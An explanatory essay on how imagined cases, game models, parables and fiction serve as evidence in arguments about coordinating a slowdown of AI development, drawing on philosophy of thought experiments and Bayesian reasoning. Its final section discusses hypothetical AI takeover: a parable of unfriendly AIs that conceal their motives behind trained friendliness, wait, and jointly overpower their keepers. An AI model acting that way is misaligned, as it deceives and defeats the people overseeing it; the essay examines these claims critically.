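# Fictional Thought Experiments as Evidence in Arguments about AI Coordination

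## What kinds of imagined cases are used in arguments about AI coordination?

AI coordination is joint action by companies and governments on the development of advanced artificial intelligence. They might agree to slow it down, hold one another to the same safety standards, or not build certain systems. People disagree about whether any of this is achievable, and much of the debate relies on imagined cases. Economists model games between two hypothetical firms, bloggers and novelists describe societies that handle dangerous technology better than ours does, and forecasters write step-by-step accounts of the next decade or more.

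### The problem these cases are about

Suppose two companies lead the field in AI. Both would prefer to go slowly, because a rushed system might be uncontrollable. But each fears the other will overtake it if it slows down, so both press on. Each takes the other's speed as proof that its fear was justified, and they end up in a race neither wanted. This is a coordination problem, a situation in which each party's best choice depends on what the others choose, and they may all end up worse off than necessary.

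In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Katzke and Futerman assign payoffs to a game in which the United States and China each choose whether to race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If both hold back, each scores 10. If both race, each scores 1. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. A country that expects its rival to hold back does better to hold back too (10 against 2), and a country that expects its rival to race does better to race (1 against 0). The game therefore has two equilibria, or states in which neither country gains by changing its own behaviour alone: mutual restraint and mutual racing. Which one the countries reach depends on what each believes about the other, so Katzke and Futerman call the game a trust dilemma.

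The problem gets harder if the lone racer scores 12 instead of 2, perhaps because arriving first brings lasting dominance. Racing then scores higher whatever the rival does, even though both sides would still prefer 10 each to 1 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) described the AI companies' position in those terms. Trust does not solve a prisoner's dilemma, because a country that is certain of its rival's restraint still gains by racing, so something has to change the scores. Strictly speaking, a prisoner's dilemma falls outside the definition above, because each side's best choice no longer depends on the other's, but in arguments about AI "coordination problem" commonly covers both.

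People inside the race describe it in much the same way. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of the leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026). They wrote that every company and every country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. In September, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent put the government's version more bluntly, in a remark quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026): "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." His claim rests on a forecast of what China's government would do if the United States paused, a situation nobody has observed. If the game is a trust dilemma, the forecast may be partly self-fulfilling, because a rival who hears it has less reason to hold back.

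### Why so many of the cases are imaginary

Bessent's forecast is harder to judge because the United States and China have never agreed to slow AI down, and superintelligence, which such an agreement would restrain, does not exist yet. The signatories of the July statement wrote that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to pace AI progress deliberately.

Some parts of the imagined coordination have since appeared. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, divided the work of pacing AI development into three steps. In the first, a company lets outside evaluators work inside it, which it can do on its own. In the second, companies in democratic countries agree on common limits on the pace of development, in some cases with government support because of legal obstacles. The third is a worldwide arrangement that includes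 authoritarian governments. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei reported that evaluators had begun work at Anthropic and that the White House had taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents. The limits on pace were still an outline for a law. Eli Lifland, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), urged the United States to pause and try to negotiate an international slowdown. No such deal is in force yet, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains the full text of an example treaty, with commentary.

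Katzke and Futerman draw on historical evidence from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspection thorough enough to prove that a state is complying may also expose its military secrets. This evidence comes from real cases, but they involve other weapons, so applying it to AI takes further argument. Katzke and Futerman think the same problem arises for military AI in general. They are more hopeful about a ban on developing superintelligence, because they expect inspectors could distinguish that work from most civilian work.

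Researchers can also run experiments on small pieces of the problem. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reduces the race to a repeated game in which each player chooses Safe or Unsafe in every round. Unsafe always has the higher payoff within a round (2.4 against 1 if the other player is safe, 2 against 0.6 if not). Two players who are always unsafe even do better than two who are always safe, before accounting for the risk of disaster that builds up over the game. Once the maximum risk passes about 13 percent, mutual safety has the higher expected payoff. A game's designers can choose that risk, but nobody can set it for a real civilization. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* lists physical, technological, ethical and financial limits as reasons why a real experiment may be impossible. A trial of AI treaties would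 face most of these limits, because there is only one Earth and a control group would have to be left to race.

### The kinds of case

The broadest term is *thought experiment*: an imagined situation that someone works through to learn about a question outside it. Philosophers have not settled on a definition, as Brown and Stuart point out in *Thought Experiments*, but they largely agree on the standard examples and on the procedure, which is to imagine a situation, observe what happens and draw a conclusion. In an AI example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it holds off, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one instead, which it considers equally disastrous. A government that cares only about its own survival will then build, because that is the smaller risk. If the 20 percent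 were 5 percent, the same government would hold off. The case therefore helps show how such a government would reason, but not which numbers are right.

An *intuition pump* is a thought experiment designed to produce a particular intuitive judgement. The philosopher Daniel Dennett coined the term to criticize John Searle's "Chinese room", a story about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding any of it. In *Intuition Pumps* (1996), Dennett said that such cases are "not arguments, they're stories", but that they are fine when used correctly. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* opens with a scene from *The Lord of the Rings* in which two Hobbits try to rouse Treebeard, a talking tree who needs a whole day to greet another tree, while an army cuts down his forest. The scene gives readers an immediate sense that politics is slow compared with AI, but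 it contains no information about how long any actual legislature takes to pass a law.

An *invented society* is a fictional civilization described in enough detail for readers to compare it with the real one. The best-known example in AI circles is dath ilan, created by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Dath Ilan*, by Yudkowsky and Ravid, describes it as a parallel Earth that is much better at coordination.

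A *formal model* is also an imagined situation, stated as equations or exact rules so that anyone can derive what follows. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety research moves at a steady rate. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Racing is the only equilibrium when the risk is low, and pacing is the only one when it is high. At risk levels in between, both are equilibria.

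A *scenario* is a dated, step-by-step account of one possible future. Its author may offer it as a forecast, a plan or an exploration. *AI 2027* is a scenario, and so is *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040.

These kinds overlap. The case of the United States on the brink of superintelligence is a thought experiment, but it contains enough arithmetic to resemble a small formal model. A scenario can work as an intuition pump for a reader who ignores its dates. Knowing what an author wants a case to show is therefore more useful than knowing which kind it is.

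### Five claims and one short story

Here is a story about a treaty.

> Two rival countries, Arden and Belmar, sign a treaty that caps the size of the AI systems their companies may train. Each sends inspectors to live beside the other's data centres. In the fourth year, a company in Belmar starts a forbidden training run at night. Arden's inspectors notice the surge in electricity use within a week, Belmar's government shuts the run down, and Arden stays in the treaty. Ten years after the signing, the treaty still holds. Scientists have used the time to learn how to make very powerful AI safe, and the two countries lift the cap together.

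Somebody might tell this story in support of any of five claims.

| Kind of claim | What it asserts | The claim about the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Something could exist or happen at all | Rival countries could keep an AI treaty for ten years |
| Mechanism | One thing would bring about another, and how | Inspection would keep them in it, by making cheating visible |
| Likelihood | Something will probably happen | A treaty like this one would probably last ten years |
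| Feasibility | Real actors could bring something about from where they now stand | Today's governments could get such a treaty signed and working |
| Value | An outcome would be good or bad | Ten years of slower AI would be worth the cost |

The story is most useful for showing that something is possible. One coherent case in which rivals keep an AI treaty is enough to refute the claim that they never can. The philosopher Roy Sorensen calls such thought experiments "necessity refuters", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. But the case must be coherent. If large training runs left no trace that an inspector could find, a story in which inspectors found them would be no better as evidence than one about a perpetual-motion machine.

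The story proposes a mechanism in which inspectors see cheating and cheating brings a response, so there is nothing to gain from it. A reader can check each of these steps outside the story, for instance by asking engineers what a data centre's electricity use reveals. Katzke and Futerman defend much the same mechanism without a story, arguing that when each side can see the other defect and would respond in kind, neither has a reason to defect first. The story mostly helps readers picture a claim that this reasoning supports.

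The story doesn't support the claim about likelihood, because a version in which the treaty collapses in the third year would be just as easy to write. Yudkowsky illustrates the problem in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007) with a parody in which the hero boards an alien spacecraft carrying a titanium sword with 30 percent probability and an iron crowbar with 20 percent. A forecaster can assign probabilities to several outcomes like this, but a storyteller has to choose one. Each added detail (at night, in the fourth year, within a week) also makes the story less likely, because it is one more thing that has to come true.

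The story also doesn't help show whether coordination is feasible, because it opens with the signing. Real governments would have to get past suspicion, lobbying and the sums of money at stake before they could sign anything. A story about feasibility would have to start earlier, with the world as it is.

A story can partly support a claim about value. Readers can judge that its ending would be good, and the story may help them by making a distant outcome vivid. But they are judging only that the outcome would be worth having if events went that way. They should also ask what the author left out, such as the patients who died in those ten years because they lacked a medicine that faster AI might have found.

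Authors sometimes state which claims they are making. The AI Futures Project, introducing *AI 2040*, calls its scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction" and adds that it is plausible enough to aim for. The group is therefore claiming that the scenario is desirable and feasible, but not that it is likely. Amodei, by contrast, combines two claims when he calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". A story in which a pause turns out well addresses only whether a pause is undesirable.

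### Stipulations and smuggled conclusions

The inspectors of Arden notice the forbidden training run within a week because the story's author wanted them to. This is a *stipulation*, something true in a story only because its author decided it. Even people who know this can forget it. Yudkowsky recalls a discussion in which someone cited a character from a Vernor Vinge novel, a traveller with very advanced technology who did not seem all that powerful, as a sign that linking brains to computers would not add much to intelligence. Yudkowsky indignantly objected that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised that Vinge had invented both the character and the hardware and had chosen to write him that way for his own reasons.

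Every story needs stipulations, and they are harmless in themselves. A stipulation becomes a problem when it already contains the claim the story is supposed to support, which makes it a *smuggled conclusion*. Suppose someone tells the story of Arden and Belmar to persuade a sceptic that inspectors would catch violations of an AI treaty. The story only stipulates that the inspectors catch one, which is exactly what the sceptic doubts they would do.

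Whether a sentence in an imagined case assumes something in dispute depends on the claim the case is meant to support. If the question is whether a ten-year delay would be worthwhile, the author can freely stipulate inspectors who spot violations quickly, because both sides are asking what would follow if the treaty held. The sentence about the scientists needs more scrutiny because it assumes that ten years would be enough, and how many years would be enough is a large part of what the two sides disagree about. Lifland argues that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, and does not expect researchers to be confident of making superintelligence safe within just a year or two.

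## How can a made-up case be evidence about the real world?

The story of Arden and Belmar contains no observations, because its author made up every event. Yet physicists have learned from experiments that nobody carried out. The standard example is Galileo's argument about falling bodies. Philosophers disagree about why Galileo's argument works, and their explanations lead to different conclusions about what anyone could learn from an invented treaty.

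### Galileo's falling bodies

Aristotle held that heavy bodies fall faster than light ones. In the popular account, Galileo refuted him by dropping weights from the Leaning Tower of Pisa. The philosopher James Robert Brown, in *Why Thought Experiments Transcend Empiricism*, thinks Galileo probably never did this, and points out that it would not have given the result he wanted. In air, a cannon ball lands before a musket ball. Galileo relied instead on an imagined case:

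1. Suppose Aristotle is right, so that a cannon ball falls faster than a musket ball.
2. Tie the two together. The pair weighs more than the cannon ball alone, so it should fall faster than the cannon ball.
3. But the slower musket ball should hold the cannon ball back, so the pair should fall more slowly than the cannon ball.
4. The pair cannot do both, so something in the theory is false.
5. The contradiction disappears if the cannon ball, the musket ball and the pair all fall at the same speed.

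The first four steps need no measurement because they derive a contradiction from beliefs an Aristotelian already holds. The fifth step needs more, as a version with identical balls shows. Two identical musket balls fall side by side at the same speed, so tying them together should change nothing, and the pair falls as fast as one ball although it weighs twice as much. More balls can be added in the same way until the bundle weighs as much as a cannon ball. If speed depends on weight alone, the cannon ball must fall as fast as a single musket ball.

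That "if" is a claim about nature, and it could have been false. Brown notes that bodies might have fallen according to their colour, with red things falling faster than blue ones. Galileo's case would not refute that theory, because tying two red things together does not make a redder thing. In air the assumption is false. Size and shape also affect how fast things fall, which is why the cannon ball lands first.

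### Where the knowledge comes from

Brown thinks the case gives us *a priori* knowledge of nature, meaning knowledge that does not rest on experience. No new data came in between Aristotle's theory and Galileo's, and the example of colour shows that Galileo's theory is not a truth of logic. The reasoning also extends to any property that adds up when bodies are joined, such as height or volume, and Brown thinks this extension goes too far beyond people's experience to be derived from that experience. To explain how we could have such knowledge, he borrows from the logician Kurt Gödel, who believed that people can perceive mathematical objects much as they see physical ones. Brown thinks a few thought experiments let people perceive laws of nature in a similar way. He accepts that people can misperceive, and he does not regard the Galileo example as decisive on its own.

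John Norton, in *Why Thought Experiments do not Transcend Empiricism*, replies that thought experiments are ordinary arguments in picturesque form. As an empiricist, he holds that all knowledge of the world comes from experience and that thinking can only transform what somebody already knows. On this view, anything Galileo's case teaches about nature must come from its premises. Some of these premises are explicit, while others are left unstated because they are so familiar. The remaining details don't affect the result, which would be the same if Galileo had used a brick and a pebble.

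Norton uses a thought experiment to show how little vivid detail proves. An electric motor drives a generator, the generator's current feeds back to the motor, and a shiny brass wattmeter shows a surplus of power. The scene is at least as vivid as Galileo's, but it violates the conservation of energy. In a related objection to Brown, Norton argues that we know a great deal about when ordinary sight fails, for instance in weak light or with one eye covered, but nothing comparable about when our perception of natural laws would fail.

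Tamar Gendler (1998), in *Galileo and the indispensability of scientific thought experiment*, argues that reasoning about particular things in an imaginary scenario can justify a conclusion that a straightforward argument from the same information would not. On Norton's account of her position, readers ask themselves what they would expect in the situation. Their answers may draw on experience they have never put into words.

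The physicist Ernst Mach called this "instinctive knowledge". One of his favourite examples, which Brown retells, is a chain that Simon Stevin imagined lying over two frictionless slopes that meet at the top. It is hard to say whether the chain will slide, or which way. Stevin then imagined adding links underneath to make a closed loop. The loop obviously stays still, because otherwise it would go round for ever. The added links hang symmetrically and pull equally on both sides, so the original chain must also have been in balance. A reader can see this without being able to state the physical law behind it.

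Some philosophers explain such cases with *mental models*, representations of a situation from which a person can read off further facts. Someone who hears that the fork is to the left of the plate and the knife is to its right can picture the three in a row and see that the fork is to the left of the knife. Norton answers that the picture is reliable only because its layout matches how space works. He says that a layout with slots for any three objects is already a rule of inference, so the mental model is an argument.

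Norton and Gendler can agree that what a reader learns comes from experience, but they disagree about whether the reader must be able to state it as premises. On Norton's view, anyone who offers a story about an AI treaty as evidence must list the story's assumptions for the audience. Gendler's view allows that an experienced diplomat may be justified in feeling that no official would behave as Belmar's do, even if the diplomat can't explain why. The diplomat's reaction would then carry some weight, but the same reaction from someone who has never dealt with a government would not.

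### Thought experiments with opposite results

Any account of thought experiments also has to explain their failures. Norton tests the rival accounts on pairs of thought experiments that support contradictory results. One ancient pair concerns whether the universe is infinite. Archytas imagined standing at the edge of the universe and stretching out his stick. It would be absurd if he could not, and if he could, there must be something beyond the edge. Aristotle imagined an infinitely long pointer that starts parallel to an infinitely long line and turns towards it. By the time it has turned 20 degrees it has crossed the line, but it had already crossed at 10 degrees, and at 5. No angle is the first at which it crosses, so it seems that it never does, which is impossible. Aristotle concluded that the universe cannot be infinite.

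Norton's helicopter example helps show where such reasoning goes wrong. A rotor generates lift by pushing air down. If it moves a mass *m* of air each second at speed *v*, the lift is *mv*. Doubling the rotor's radius quadruples the area it sweeps. If the rotor also turns at half the speed, it moves 2*m* of air each second at *v*/2, so the lift is 2*m* × *v*/2, which is still *mv*. Repeating these changes forever gives an infinitely large rotor that does not turn but still produces lift. The opposing thought experiment starts with a rotor at rest, which has no lift. Doubling its size any number of times still produces none, so an infinitely large rotor at rest has no lift.

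The first version fails at its last step. Every rotor in the series moves some air, but the infinite one moves none, and lift requires moving air. Norton insists on finding the mistake inside the thought experiment in this way, even if we know from another source that the conclusion is wrong. He holds that the mistake is always a false premise or a bad inference, as in any failed argument. He also warns that supporters of virtually every scientific theory, including profoundly false ones, have had little trouble finding thought experiments to support it.

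Stories about AI treaties come in opposed pairs too. In a rival version of Arden and Belmar, the inspectors take two years to notice the forbidden training run. By then Belmar has its powerful AI, and Arden leaves the treaty. Unlike the two rotor cases, these stories are compatible, because each describes something that might happen. Their tellers disagree only if one concludes that inspection keeps rivals in a treaty and the other concludes that it doesn't. That disagreement depends on how quickly inspectors would notice a violation. Writing the opposite story is an easy way to find the premise that matters. It resembles Dennett's advice to vary the details of an intuition pump and see whether the intuition survives.

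### Whether the case is typical

Norton holds that the mark of a successful thought experiment is in the thought experiment itself, so people can judge it by reading it and thinking it through. Stuart (2020), in *The Material Theory of Induction and the Epistemology of Thought Experiments*, argues that this conflicts with Norton's own theory of induction, a kind of reasoning that includes drawing conclusions about some cases from others.

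A chemist who finds that one pure sample of bismuth melts at 271 degrees Celsius can conclude that other pure samples will too, but finding that one piece of wax melts at 91 degrees doesn't justify the same conclusion about all wax. Both inferences generalize from one sample to all samples. The first is justified because pure samples of an element generally share a melting point. According to Norton's *material theory of induction*, facts like this one justify inductive inferences, rather than the form of the inferences.

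Stuart applies this to thought experiments that are inductive. Einstein imagined one observer shut in a chest on Earth and another in a chest being pulled upward at a steadily increasing speed, far from any planet. Neither can tell by observation which chest they are in. The conclusion that *all* physical phenomena would be the same in both places goes well beyond anything the two observers tried. In earlier work that Stuart quotes, Norton wrote that this step requires the case to be typical. Whether it is typical depends on the rest of physics, so a reader cannot find out by studying Einstein's description, and a verdict on the thought experiment may change as physics does.

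The clash also weakens Norton's general thesis, because he reached it by induction from the thought experiments he had examined. Stuart proposes that Norton keep his view for deductive thought experiments, whose conclusions follow strictly from their premises. For inductive ones, Norton would claim only that whoever interprets the imagined result should set out that final step as an argument, so that others can check the facts it relies on.

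Stuart's objection applies more strongly to stories about institutions than to most physics. The step from "this treaty held" to "treaties like this hold" is inductive, and it assumes that the case is typical, which is just what a sceptic doubts. Treaties are also more like wax than bismuth, because they vary in their members, in what they forbid and in how easily anyone can check compliance. The history of arms control raises the same difficulty, but it at least records what some governments did.

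Alex Fisher, in *In defence of fictional examples*, argues that fiction can sometimes establish that a phenomenon occurs in the real world if it is suitably constrained, for instance by real social and historical conditions. Fisher's example comes from the philosopher Miranda Fricker, who used *To Kill a Mockingbird* to illustrate testimonial injustice, in which prejudice leads people to give a speaker too little credit. The characters are invented, but readers recognise the racial attitudes and know that they have led to similar injustices in real life. The economist Robert Sugden defends economic models on similar grounds, as invented worlds that can be credible likenesses of the real one.

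For contrast, Fisher cites Katherine Furman's criticism of the "ticking bomb" case, in which torturing a suspect is the only way to stop a terrorist attack. The case stipulates that torture works, but people under torture often say false things to make it stop. A reader may therefore accept torture in the story but reject it in any situation likely to arise. Under Fisher's condition, a story about managers who cut corners because a competitor is catching up could illustrate something real, since readers know of such managers. Readers know much less that could constrain a story about life ten years into a worldwide cap on AI.

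### Yudkowsky on fictional evidence

A case chosen because it makes a good story is especially unlikely to be typical. Yudkowsky's 2007 essay is about the mistake of treating such cases as evidence. LessWrong's page on *generalization from fictional evidence* defines this mistake as drawing conclusions about the real world from statements "invented and selected for the purpose of writing fiction". Yudkowsky had used the term since a talk in 2003.

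*The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asks when you last saw a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct, without warning and with nothing to replace it. Bostrom thinks this may be much more probable than human heroes defeating an invasion of monsters or robots, but it would make a dull film. Someone who counted the endings of invasion films would learn what audiences like and nothing about humanity's chances. Correcting for the audience's taste would not help much, because the events in a film are not a sample of anything. A pollster who has interviewed too many old people can give young people's answers more weight, but only because every answer came from a real person.

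Yudkowsky argues that people can treat films as historical cases, even though few viewers take them for prophecy. Nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of the nuclear war in the *Terminator* films. But when he raised the prospect of a very smart AI, people asked whether that hadn't led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if they were citing the fall of an Italian city-state. He compares this with ordinary learning. A person who has seen three zebras reasonably expects the fourth to be similar. In the same way, a viewer who has seen three Borg, the cold half-machine people of *Star Trek*, comes to expect that anyone with a computer linked to their brain would be cold too, although nobody has ever met a Borg.

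A few successful predictions can make fiction seem better at predicting the future than it is. One commenter on *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* observed that people remember Arthur C. Clarke for geostationary satellites and forget all the space pirates who navigated by slide rule. Another commenter defended science fiction because people who have never read any tend to imagine the future as the present with silver jumpsuits, and reading a hundred different futures corrects this. That defence does not depend on any of those futures being accurate.

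Wei Dai (2010) gives a similar reply in *Fictional Evidence vs. Fictional Insight*. Fiction may provide little evidence, but it can provide *insight*, often by suggesting a hypothesis that the reader had not considered and should have given some probability. A perfect reasoner would already have considered it, but people have limited time and imagination, so a novel can correct the omission without supplying any data. A story that isn't evidence itself can also remind readers of evidence they already have. The story of Arden and Belmar, for example, may remind a reader of a real inspection that went badly.

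A story can also expose an assumption that people did not know they were making. In *Orwell and fictional evidence for dictatorship stability* (2013), Stuart Armstrong noticed that he and others had argued that an established dictatorship would last forever unless a revolution overthrew it. He traced the assumption to novels like *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and compared it with history. Robespierre's own government deposed him less than a year into the Terror. The worst of Stalinism ended when Stalin died, and Gorbachev opened up the Soviet system from the top. Armstrong found very little evidence that dictatorships last especially long or cannot reform themselves, though he allowed that surveillance technology might change this.

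One commenter replied that Armstrong's history was itself selective. Anyone who begins with the most brutal rulers will find that their successors were milder, just as the children of very tall parents tend to be shorter than their parents. Real cases can mislead too if someone picks them for their drama. But a critic can check Armstrong's list by adding the regimes he left out and counting again, which isn't possible with Oceania because Orwell made it up.

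### The likelihood ratio of a story

Some sentences in novels are reliable. Stokke (2025), in *Fiction as a defeater*, cites A. S. Byatt's novel *The Children's Book*, which correctly states that the Fabian Society branched out of the Fellowship of the New Life in 1884. Byatt was following the historical record, so if the split had happened in 1885, she would have written 1885. But Stokke argues that reading the sentence in the novel doesn't justify believing it unless the reader also has some reason to think that this part of the book follows the facts.

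Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the point exact. In the form that uses odds, it is:

> odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

If C is the claim and S is the fact that the author wrote this story, then in symbols:

> P(C|S) / P(not C|S) = (P(C) / P(not C)) × (P(S|C) / P(S|not C))

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. It compares how likely the author would be to write the story if the claim is true with how likely the author would be to write it if the claim is false.

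Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that an AI treaty between the United States and China would last ten years once signed. *Arden and Belmar* comes from an author who likes hopeful endings and knows nothing about treaties, so she is as likely to write the story whether such treaties last or collapse. If that probability is 30 percent in both cases, the likelihood ratio is 0.30/0.30 = 1, and the odds stay at 1 to 4. The 30 percent is arbitrary because it cancels out. Whenever an author would have written the same story whether or not the claim was true, the ratio is 1, and the story, however well written, should not change a reader's probability.

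Now suppose the author spent twenty years as a weapons inspector. If such treaties tend to last, she has a 30 percent chance of writing this story. If they tend to collapse, she has probably seen it happen and would write something gloomier, so the chance is only 15 percent. The ratio is 2, so the odds rise to 1 to 2, and the reader's probability goes from 20 to about 33 percent. All the increase comes from the inspector's experience. A reader who already knew her opinion of such treaties would learn nothing from the story, and one who didn't could ask her. Yudkowsky makes the same allowance when he says a novelist's choices deserve "an appropriate weight of evidence" as choices.

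He also uses this arithmetic to criticise debates that begin with a film. He counts evidence in bits, each of which doubles the odds. A picture of the future as specific as *The Matrix*, in which machines keep people in capsules, might start at odds of 1 to 2<sup>100</sup>. Raising those odds to 1 to 4 would take 98 bits of evidence, and making the picture nearly certain would take only a handful more. Someone who opens a discussion by asking whether AI will put us in capsules has skipped those 98 bits, which are almost all the evidence needed.

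The ratio depends on the claim as well as the author. Suppose a sceptic holds that an enforceable AI treaty is an incoherent idea. If the sceptic is right, a careful author who tried to describe such a treaty in detail would keep running into contradictions, so a detailed description without any is more probable if the sceptic is wrong. The story of a treaty can therefore have a ratio above 1 for the claim that such a treaty is possible, but a ratio of 1 for the claim that it would probably last. The first ratio depends on contradictions showing up in the writing, which doesn't always happen, as Norton's shiny wattmeter shows.

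Bayes' rule, used this way, measures only what readers should infer from the fact that somebody wrote the story. It assumes that readers have already worked out everything that follows from their own beliefs, which, as Wei Dai points out, nobody has. Even if Galileo would have published his thought experiment regardless of how bodies really fell, his readers could still have followed the steps and found the contradiction in Aristotle's theory. A story with a likelihood ratio of 1 can likewise contain a good argument, which readers can judge without the story.

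### From falling bodies to institutions

A made-up case can expose a contradiction in someone's beliefs about AI, as the first part of Galileo's case does for beliefs about falling bodies. Suppose someone believes that China's government will race to build superintelligence whatever the United States does, and also that China is racing only because the United States is. In an imagined case where the United States stops, the first belief implies that China carries on and the second implies that it stops too. This shows, without any information about China, that the person has to give up one of the beliefs.

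But the imagined case does not show which belief to give up. Norton argues that when any argument ends in a contradiction, logic alone does not determine which premise to reject. Whether China would stop is a question about how a particular government would behave, and most stories about AI coordination are meant to answer such questions.

Arguments about such questions resemble the second part of Galileo's case, where he concludes that all bodies fall at the same speed. To reach that conclusion, he had to assume that speed depends on weight alone. A physicist can test the assumption by pumping the air out of a tube and dropping things in it. The story of Arden and Belmar needs a similar assumption, perhaps that whether a government keeps a treaty depends only on whether it expects its rival to catch it cheating. Real governments also respond to elections, lobbying and their own mistakes,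 and nobody can remove these influences to test the assumption.

The details also matter more in the treaty story than in Galileo's. His argument would still work with a brick in place of the cannon ball, but the treaty may collapse if Arden's inspectors take two years instead of a week. And unlike a forecast about stones, a forecast about a government can be partly self-fulfilling, as Bessent's may be.

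Gendler's account is the most favourable to stories about institutions, because readers have long experience of people. They know how officials behave when hiding something embarrassing, and may sense that a scene is wrong before they can explain why. That experience can help them judge whether Belmar's government would admit to the forbidden training run within a week. It helps much less in judging what the same government would do if it were a month away from superintelligence, because no reader has seen a government in that position.

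## When does a parable support an argument, and when does it stand in for one?

Nobody has seen a superintelligence either, and the best-known recent book about one relies heavily on parables. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and they call for an international halt. Their call depends on that claim about risk. In the race games described earlier, countries race because arriving first is better than arriving second. A government that believes everyone will die whoever arrives first has no reason to hurry.

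### Dennett's test and the dragons

Dennett suggests testing an intuition pump by changing its details one at a time to see whether the judgement changes. If changing a supposedly irrelevant detail reverses the judgement, the judgement depended on that detail. In Searle's Chinese room, for example, a man following rules by hand would need an extremely long time for each reply. Some readers become less sure that nothing in the room understands Chinese when they imagine him working fast enough to hold a conversation, although speed plays no part in Searle's argument.

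Yudkowsky and Soares use one of their shortest parables, from an appendix to the book, to answer people who expect AI to improve slowly and hope this will make it safer. Suppose you tried to enslave some unfriendly dragons. It wouldn't matter much whether they grew up quickly or slowly, because once mature "they will all look at each other and nod and then roast you".

Yudkowsky and Soares change one of the parable's assumptions, the speed of growth, and the dragons still win. The parable makes at least four other assumptions, and it needs each of them.

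| Premise | A changed version | The case for it outside the parable |
|---|---|---|
| The dragons are unfriendly | They grow fond of their keepers | Training gives an AI motives that its makers cannot predict, much as evolution gave people a taste for ice cream |
| The keepers cannot detect or correct this while the dragons are small | The keepers learn to recognise a bad temper and breed it out | Companies train chatbots to sound friendly, so friendly talk reveals little about their motives |
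| Grown dragons can overpower their keepers | They never outgrow a cat | A far more capable agent could defeat people, which even critics of the book largely grant |
| The dragons all wait and then act together | One matures early, attacks alone and loses | Safety methods must work the first time an AI is strong enough to win, though this does not explain why no AI would try too early |

Fond dragons and cat-sized dragons are harmless however fast they grow, so those two changes remove the roasting without making speed important. The other two changes make speed important because keepers who can study a dragon's temper, or who survive an early attack and learn from it, gain something from every extra year. The judgement that speed hardly matters therefore depends on the second and fourth premises, which are the ones a believer in slow progress would dispute.

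Whether this is a fault depends on which claim the parable is used against. One coherent case in which dragons grow slowly and still kill everyone is enough to refute the claim that slow progress *guarantees* safety. But it gives no reason to doubt that slow progress would *help*, and a parable used against that weaker claim assumes its conclusion.

### The complaint that stories replace the evidence

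In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of the AI company Mechanize, object to the book's whole method. They complain that nearly every chapter opens with an allegory or is itself a story. One of the book's three parts is entirely about a fictional AI named Sable. The chapter on why AI would turn out hostile contains a dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens watching Earth, and more than 1,400 words about an invented company, Galvanic, and its AI, Mink. Barnett and colleagues found effectively no empirical research in that chapter.

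Barnett and colleagues want a theory that also predicts something about earlier, weaker systems, so that observations could refute it. They agree that demanding a real hostile superintelligence as proof would be unreasonable. They think such a theory would most naturally predict that people would catch today's AI plotting to kill everyone, which people rarely if ever do. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a chatbot's professed friendliness is weak evidence, because its makers trained it repeatedly until it professed friendliness. Barnett and colleagues think this reasoning would excuse any suspicion. A coworker who brings in home-made cookies might be generous or might be planning to poison everyone, but the poisoning is implausible without specific evidence.

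The comparison with the coworker is only partly fair. We have long experience of coworkers, and nobody corrected this one millions of times until the cookies appeared. But Barnett and colleagues are right that weak evidence of friendliness is not itself evidence of hostility.

The complaint about stories is strongest against the book's boldest claim, the one in its title, that everyone dies. No single story can support a likelihood claim that strong, so the title depends on the general argument about what training does to an AI's motives. The Sable story makes a possibility claim, which includes some mechanism claims. It describes one way an AI could cause human extinction, which gives a reader who thinks there is no such way a sequence of steps to check.

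### Arguing before the thing exists

A reader who replied to Barnett and colleagues defended that kind of argument. The reader wrote that many of the worrying behaviours will not appear until systems are very capable, so it is silly to answer a logical argument about such systems by saying that there is no empirical evidence. An argument can be sound before its subject exists. For example, an engineer can show that a planned bridge would collapse. But the engineer's premises about steel come from tests on steel, and the book's premises about training are also partly about neural networks that already exist.

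The central premise comes from a comparison with evolution. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, and it produced people who love ice cream. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the results of gradient descent, which trains a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers (parameters) to improve its score, to be just as hard to predict. Barnett and colleagues reply that gradient descent adjusts every parameter directly, while evolution could change only the genome, which contains very little information compared with a brain and nothing that the brain learns during life. They think gradient descent is more like upbringing, because a child raised where everybody condemns lending at interest will predictably grow up to condemn it too.

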